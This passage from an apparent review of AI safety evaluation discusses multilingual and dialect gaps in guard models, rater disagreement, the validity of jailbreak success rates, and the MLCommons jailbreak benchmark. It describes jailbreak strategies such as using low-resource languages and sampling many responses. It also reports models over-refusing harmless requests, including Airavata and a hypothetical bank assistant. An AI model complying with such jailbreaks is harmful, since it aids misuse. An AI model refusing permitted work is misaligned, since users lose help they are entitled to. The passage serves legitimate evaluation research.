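It is also unclear which users the models served better. Users who stated a Black or Singaporean identity mostly got vague answers about a former congressman's crimes, which mentioned only "legal trouble", while users who wrote in dialect learned that he had gone to prison. Haq and Saldías treat blunter answers as a loss of protection, but many users would prefer them.

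Not all models refuse some groups of users more often than others. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that GPT-4 and a Llama model were equally willing to give career advice regardless of the user's identity, though their tone varied.

### How large is the language gap?

Safety training and guard models depend on examples, and most languages have few. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful requests by using languages with little training data. They counted a request as successful if it worked in any of several languages, so the rate for a single language was lower. The version of GPT-4 they tested is long out of date.

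More recently, *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested the guard model ShieldGemma-27B on requests for misinformation in eight languages. The model flagged 6% of the requests in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo, a Nigerian language with tens of millions of speakers. With rates this low, it offered little protection in any language.

A guard model may work poorly on local forms of a language, even one with plenty of training data. *TWGuard* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on Mandarin as people write it online in Taiwan. The model missed 58 of 133 unsafe texts (43.6%) and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. Many of the missed texts used local slang or expressed hostility indirectly.

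Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they tested OpenAI's filter. It caught 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English. The rate was 31.9% in standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. The gap between German and Bavarian was larger than any gap among the three standard languages. These prompts were also machine translations, so the exact differences are uncertain.

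Filters can also block too much in languages other than English. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, mentions recent findings that filters flag too much content in German.

Fukui (2026) claims in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* that safety instructions can make models behave worse in some languages. Fukui simulated groups of ten AI characters under pressure from an authority figure, in 16 languages. In the first study, giving more of the characters a safety instruction lowered an index of "collective pathology" in English but raised it in Japanese. Fukui calls the Japanese result "alignment backfire".

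The method is too weak to support that conclusion. The index puts three measures on a common scale, then adds the share of messages with private thoughts to the share with sexual words and subtracts the share with protective words. A character who objects to a sexual demand by naming it could therefore raise the score, and so could one who puts private thoughts in brackets. On a more direct measure, the instruction seems to have helped in Japanese. When the authority figure demanded silence, 74% of responses were refusals if every character had the instruction, compared with 52% if none did. The safety instruction was in English whatever language the characters spoke. A later study found the Japanese effect in only some models. The first study, which produced the reversal, was exploratory, although the abstract describes all four studies as preregistered.

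### Whose judgement sets the threshold?

All of these error rates assume that someone has correctly labelled each message as harmful or harmless. People often disagree about the label. Suppose that 20% of raters from group A and 70% from group B find a certain message threatening. These figures are invented. If three-quarters of the raters come from group A, the share who find it threatening is

$$0.75 \times 0.20 + 0.25 \times 0.70 = 0.325$$

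A majority vote then labels the message harmless. If three-quarters of the annotators come from group B, 57.5% of all annotators consider the same message harmful, and the vote labels it harmful. A filter trained on either set of labels would apply one group's judgement to everyone.

Raters' judgments also depend on what they know about the writer. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. When workers had no further information, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were also told to consider the writer's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

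In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how differences in ratings between demographic groups affect preference training. In their study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

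The team then trained seven models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings became about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal, so no group had a single standard that a developer could adopt.

The researchers next compared ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each one lowered a model's toxicity score:

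| Treatment of the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Use only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives improves safety, but part of the advantage may come from having more data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the strictest method discarded most of the training examples. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, even though it hides who disagreed, which suggests that graded scores helped the models more than minority views did.

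Training for more than one value also led to a smaller improvement on toxicity. Models trained only to be less toxic improved by 0.243, while those also trained for emotional awareness improved by 0.159, about a third less. The second group did not gain significantly more emotional awareness than the first. Although the study was about plural values, it used a single judge, GPT-4o-mini, to score both properties.

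### What would equal protection cost?

Equal error rates are a reasonable goal, but a developer can reach them in harmful ways. In the invented filter example, suppose the service receives 900 harmful messages in dialect A and 100 in dialect B. The filter misses 90 (10%) in dialect A and 25 (25%) in dialect B, for a total of 115. Making it miss 25% in both dialects would close the gap, but the filter would then miss 250 messages, and users of dialect B would be no safer. Lowering the threshold for dialect B would protect its users better but block more of their harmless messages.

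A filter with the same error rates for every group can still treat groups differently. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones in each of two groups. If 10% of the first group's messages are harmful and 1% of the second's are, about 17% of the first group's blocked messages are harmless, compared with about 69% of the second group's. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that several basic definitions of group fairness can hold together only in highly restricted cases, a result that Ali and colleagues connect to preference training.

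Developers do not necessarily have to accept large gaps between groups of users in exchange for safety. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, there was almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones, although with so few models, a moderate trade-off is still possible. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with only 0.2% of harmful ones, while Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

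Adapting a safeguard to each user raises a privacy problem, because the system has to know or guess who the user is. A filter with a separate threshold for African American English would have to estimate the dialect of every message. Sap and colleagues estimated dialect with a tool built from the locations of 60 million tweets and census data on race. Dialect is an imperfect sign of race, since many African Americans do not use African American English and some other people do. A company that recorded the estimates would still hold sensitive guesses about its users' race, which most of them never agreed to share. Under contextual integrity, that could violate their privacy even if the data never leaked.

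A more lenient threshold for one dialect would also be open to abuse, because anyone could imitate the dialect to get past the filter.

Training one filter on many dialects and languages avoids much of the loss of privacy that comes from identifying each user's group. The developer needs labelled examples from each group for training and testing, which paid volunteers could provide, but the finished filter can work without identifying anyone's group. Some loss of privacy remains, because the developer must know which group at least some real users belong to in order to check whether the filter works equally well for them.

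## What does separate evaluation cost, and what would a joint test need?

To find out whether a safeguard works equally well for everyone, a tester has to combine a fairness question with a test from another area. The jailbreak benchmark released by the consortium MLCommons in October 2026 covers eight models and eleven kinds of harm but reports no results by user group. Researchers have measured many flaws in safety tests, including some that another area had already learned to look for, but not how many of these flaws would disappear if the areas worked together.

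### What each area could borrow

Fairness researchers often ask whether a test measures the concept in its name. In 2021 Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that many fairness harms come from a mismatch between a concept and how people measure it. The same year, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four widely used fairness benchmarks and found that they lacked clear statements of what they measured.

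Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) build on this work in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* and ask the same question about five benchmarks of harmful requests. They collected responses from 13 open models and scored the same responses with each benchmark's method. Although all five benchmarks take their categories from AI companies' usage policies, the share of responses rated unsafe for one set of prompts ranged from about 12% to 97%.

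They also tested whether the benchmarks rank models in the same order. If two benchmarks both measure privacy harm, their privacy rankings should be more similar to each other than a privacy ranking is to the fraud ranking from the same benchmark. Only four of ten harm categories passed this kind of check. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not for privacy or hate, which privacy and toxicity researchers have studied for years. The analysis is exploratory because it covers only 13 models.

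For one of the five benchmarks, the developers selected prompts with Jigsaw's Perspective classifier, a tool from toxicity research, without the caution now advised when using it. This favoured prompts that sounded toxic over those that asked for something clearly harmful. The scoring methods disagreed more about responses to the selected prompts than about any others.

Toxicity researchers have long studied disagreement among raters, as Sap and colleagues did when they told some crowd workers a tweet's dialect. Benchmark developers often remove such disagreement instead. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which the developers of 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels, often by requiring a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline cases. This makes the labels more consistent but can exclude messages that one group finds threatening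 and another does not.

Jailbreaking researchers test defences against people who change their approach when it fails. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the benchmarks it reviewed (68%) use single, isolated exchanges, so they can't test this within a conversation. A privacy test with only direct questions can similarly miss leaks that other prompts would reveal, as the defended version of Mistral-7B showed.

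Privacy researchers who plant secrets in training data know the right answer in advance. Jailbreaking researchers could similarly mix expert-labelled responses into those a judge scores, then count the judge's mistakes on them. Differential privacy is harder to apply to jailbreaking, because a guarantee about training records doesn't help predict whether a model will comply with a dangerous request.

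### Comparing attack success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the fairness researchers' question to jailbreaking. It sets out two conditions under which attack success rates can show that one system is safer than another, or one attack stronger. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). The team included Wallach and A. Feder Cooper, who also studies memorisation.

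A published comparison of two attacks fails the test of conceptual coherence. It reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. But the new attack produced 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if any of them succeeded, while the older attack produced only one. With 392 responses, an attack that had an independent 1% chance of success on each would score $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%.

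Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a version of Llama 2 without a jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study of 17 attacks had reported 88% for the best one, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a new attack should at least do better than repeating the request.

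Changing the number of attempts can even reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack led another by 32 percentage points, but fell 50 points behind after they changed how many responses each attack could use and how one of the attacks searched for a wording.

A measurement of jailbreaking can be invalid because of the requests it uses. The study of 17 attacks included ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against OpenAI's policy and judged that only one clearly asked for a violation, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

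The judge is another source of error. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of attacks that succeed, $\mathrm{TPR}$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $\mathrm{FPR}$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one response per request, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1 - \alpha)$$

In an example from the same paper, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The formula nevertheless gives measured success rates of 46% and 60%, because the judge's error rates differ between the systems. For the system that scores 46%, the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. For the other, these rates are 90% and 30%. Toxicity classifiers create the same problem when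 their error rates differ between dialects.

Judge errors also help explain why two judges gave such different results for one family of attacks in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. The judge that counted more attacks as successful looked only for refusal phrases. The researchers read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods with human labels and also found that the choice of method was an important source of variation. More structured methods can agree with people more reliably.

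### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons brings together companies and researchers to develop AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, set out to close four gaps in earlier jailbreak tests:

- Jailbreak studies usually write their own definition of harm. MLCommons uses the standard from its general safety benchmark and controls the whole process, from the choice of requests to the grades.
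- A judge's mistakes can look like a model's failures, so the team compares its automated judge with human labels and publishes the error rates.
- Studies choose attacks and harms without a shared scheme. MLCommons sorts attacks into a published classification and states which kinds it leaves out.
- Public prompts can help attackers, and developers can train models to pass them. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret but lets authorised auditors examine them.

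The team sent 264 harmful requests, 24 for each kind of harm, to eight models with downloadable weights. It sent them first in plain form and then as jailbreaks, and counted results from eleven attacks. The main measure is the resilience gap, the fall in the share of safe responses:

$$\mathrm{RG} = P(\text{safe} \mid \text{plain request}) - P(\text{safe} \mid \text{jailbreak})$$

| Kind of harm | Unsafe responses, plain | Unsafe responses, jailbreak | Gap in percentage points |
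|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Hate and privacy have small gaps partly because the models already did badly on the plain requests, with 34 unsafe responses out of 192 in each category. A developer who looked only at the gap might think the models handled these areas well. The plain rates don't describe ordinary use, though, because the team kept requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, and favoured those that most models had handled safely.

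The gap, 7.57 points overall, also differed greatly between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so it must have averaged close to zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained. Harmless requests in the same style would help to test this, but the published results include none. Maple and colleagues say they may distinguish refusals based on style from refusals based on harmful content in future work.

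The judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses in the calibration data and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With these error rates, it would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% on the benchmark, even if every response were safe, but the reported rate is 18.65%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark, so readers can't use the calibration error rates to correct the benchmark scores.

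The human labels need more work too. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was unsafe (0.88). They agreed less on whether a response treated the harm as acceptable (0.54) or gave useful help with it (0.63). One person labelled each of the remaining 819 responses, so the team could not measure disagreement on those.

The benchmark does not cover multi-turn conversations, attackers who adapt, images, agents that use tools, or models available only through a company's service. Maple and colleagues plan to add more human labels, a better judge and more attacks, but they do not list a breakdown by user group among these improvements.

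### Which benchmarks do researchers use?

A good benchmark improves research only if people use it. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 31 benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's release, covering jailbreaking, hallucination, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of a model. Two researchers spent more than 220 hours trying to run the benchmarks' code.

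About 12 of the benchmarks (39%) ran as published, nine ran after repairs, three did not run, and seven had no public code to test. Chu and colleagues conclude that the other 61% needed modification, but that figure includes the seven that could not be tested. Still, if every team repairs a benchmark in its own way, two papers that name the same benchmark may report results from different tests.

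Benchmarks with a prominent author got more citations, with a correlation of 0.71 between citations per day and the highest author h-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a researcher's work. Benchmarks with working code also got more citations than those without accessible code, but standard measures of code quality had no clear relationship with citations. These are only correlations, and prominent researchers may also design better tests. Still, they suggest that a joint benchmark will need working code and well-known supporters for researchers in all four areas to adopt it.

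The study also found ethical guidance in only 6% of the repositories. One widely cited project had published 1,803 responses to jailbreaks. MLCommons avoids the risk of publishing such material by keeping its attacks secret, but outsiders then have to rely on its auditors.

### How much of the cost comes from separation?

Missed side effects are the best-measured drawback of testing one risk at a time. In most of the comparisons by Meng and colleagues, a defence significantly changed a risk it did not target, and a developer who tested only the targeted risk would have missed the change. Fairness tests that count refusals as passes also have a measurable drawback, because they can hide a difference between groups.

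Poor measurement is a weaker argument against separate evaluation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review of 445 AI benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which found that 27% relied at least partly on examples that were convenient to collect, and that many had unclear or contested definitions. These benchmarks mostly measure capabilities, so the split between safety and ethics can't explain their flaws. Jailbreaking researchers might write better tests if they worked with fairness researchers, but they could also learn from statisticians or psychologists.

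Some drawbacks of separate evaluation are supported only by argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when safety and ethics researchers work separately, they reinvent each other's ideas and overlook problems between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller argue that each side gives policymakers an incomplete idea of how an AI system should behave. Both claims are plausible, but neither study estimates how much work researchers have duplicated or how many policies would have been different.

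An experiment could test part of the argument by giving several specialist teams and several mixed teams the same model and the same budget, then having an independent group confirm the failures they find. If the mixed teams found more serious failures, or failures that every specialist team had missed, the difference would measure what separate evaluation misses.

### Proposals for joint work

Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and satisfies group fairness. They have not built it, and they leave open which definition of fairness it would use. They also want conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both groups. They think methods for studying a model's internals could improve bias audits, and methods for involving the public could help decide which values a model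 should follow.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would start with the problems both fields share, before the harder tasks of connecting the research communities and reconciling their moral and political views. They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including poor benchmarks and malicious use, and at least five kinds of remedy. For example, both fields work on machine unlearning and differential privacy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hope that work on shared problems will later bring the communities together.

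This order is practical because people can investigate a failure together without agreeing on why it matters most. But the two fields can ask different questions about similar topics. Both study benchmarks, for example, but ethics researchers mostly want to know whether outcomes are fair, while safety researchers look for misuse and loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they set aside disagreements that may be impossible to resolve, and that they may undervalue confrontation where a compromise would weaken regulation.

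### A joint test in numbers

Suppose a bank offers a chat assistant in two languages. Group A, with 90% of the users, writes in a language with plenty of training data. Group B, with the other 10%, writes in a language with little training data. The numbers in this example are invented.

The testers measure three failures, each with and without an attack:

- For harmful compliance, they ask for help with scams aimed at speakers of the language.
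- For over-refusal, they send harmless banking questions. In the attack condition, the questions are still harmless but resemble jailbreaks in style.
- For leakage, they plant invented records of customers from each group in the assistant's files. The records contain random account numbers, so a correct answer can't be a lucky guess.

The bank accepts a failure rate of up to 5% in ordinary use and 10% under attack. The averages below weight each group by its share of users.

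| Failure | Condition | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | No attack | 1% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Harmful compliance | Attack | 4% | 24% | 6.0% |
| Over-refusal | No attack | 3% | 9% | 3.6% |
| Over-refusal | Attack | 4% | 14% | 5.0% |
| Leakage | No attack | 0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Leakage | Attack | 1% | 11% | 2.0% |

Every average is within the limits, but group B's rates exceed them in four of the six rows. The assistant protects group B less and is also less useful to that group, so making the assistant more or less cautious would not solve both problems.

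Separate tests could easily miss this. A fairness test without attacks would find a gap of only 2 percentage points in harmful compliance, and a jailbreak test without groups would report an acceptable 6%. The joint test can compare how much an attack raises harmful compliance in each group:

$$(24 - 3) - (4 - 1) = 18 \text{ percentage points}$$

The average is also the wrong measure of deliberate misuse, because attackers can choose their language. Someone who wants the bank's assistant to help with a scam can write in group B's language and succeed 24% of the time.

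A passing grade should therefore depend on the worst group. If $r_g$ is the failure rate for group $g$ and $\tau$ is the limit for that failure and condition, the assistant passes when

$$\max_g r_g \le \tau$$

The bank could add a limit on the gap between groups, as Roytburg and Miller propose, but that limit would not be enough on its own, because making protection worse for group A would also close the gap.

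The test needs enough data on the smaller group. With 500 attacks in each language, the 20-point gap in harmful compliance has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. If the testers split a total of 500 attacks in proportion to use, group B would get only 50, and the margin would grow to about 12 points. At 500 tests for each combination of group, condition and failure, two groups require 6,000 tests and ten require 30,000.

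The judge may also be less accurate in group B's language. Suppose it recognises 75% of harmful responses in that language and wrongly flags 15% of safe ones, compared with 90% and 1% in group A's. The formula from Chouldechova and colleagues then gives true rates under attack of 15% for group B and about 3.4% for group A. Group B would still be over the limit, but the gap between the groups would be about 12 points instead of 20. The bank would need several human raters who know each language to measure these error rates, and it should record their disagreements.

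The attackers need equal time and skill in both languages, and they should be free to adapt to the assistant's answers. Otherwise the bank might conclude that the assistant is well defended when the attacks were just weak.

People who disagree about which harm matters most could run this test together, which supports the plan to start with shared problems. They would still disagree about where to set the limits. A privacy specialist might reject any leakage, while someone worried about fraud might accept more over-refusal to reduce harmful compliance.

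### What specialists would lose

A joint test has to treat models alike, so its attacks can be weaker than a specialist's. MLCommons sends every model prompts from the same set of attacks, which makes the results easier to compare but leaves out attacks that someone could develop by studying one system for a week. The research areas also assume different attackers, and an audit of hiring software may not need to assume one.

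If a company averaged a proven guarantee and a test result into a joint score, readers could no longer tell which part of the score came from a proof and which part a new attack might overturn. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, for example, holds whatever method an attacker uses, while an attack success rate describes only the attacks that someone tried.

Even within jailbreaking, a model's total score can combine several abilities without showing how well it handles each kind of request. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items to test whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which items each model passed. They hid some of the results and tried to predict them. The best method with one ability per model gave the correct result a typical probability of about 72%. A method with separate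 abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text raised this to about 77%.

These are good reasons to keep specialist tests and report their results separately. They are weaker objections to testing the same version of a model on the same user groups, because that doesn't require a combined score.

Deciding what to publish is harder in joint work. Fairness auditors usually want to name the system and the group it fails, so that people can protect themselves or demand a fix. Jailbreaking researchers often withhold such details. In the bank example, publishing the 24% figure would warn speakers of group B's language, but it would also show attackers which language to use.

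MLCommons faced a similar choice about whether to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation. Child-safety experts advised that these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse. Maple and colleagues expect to publish them in a later version, but only with margins of error, which their current judge cannot provide.
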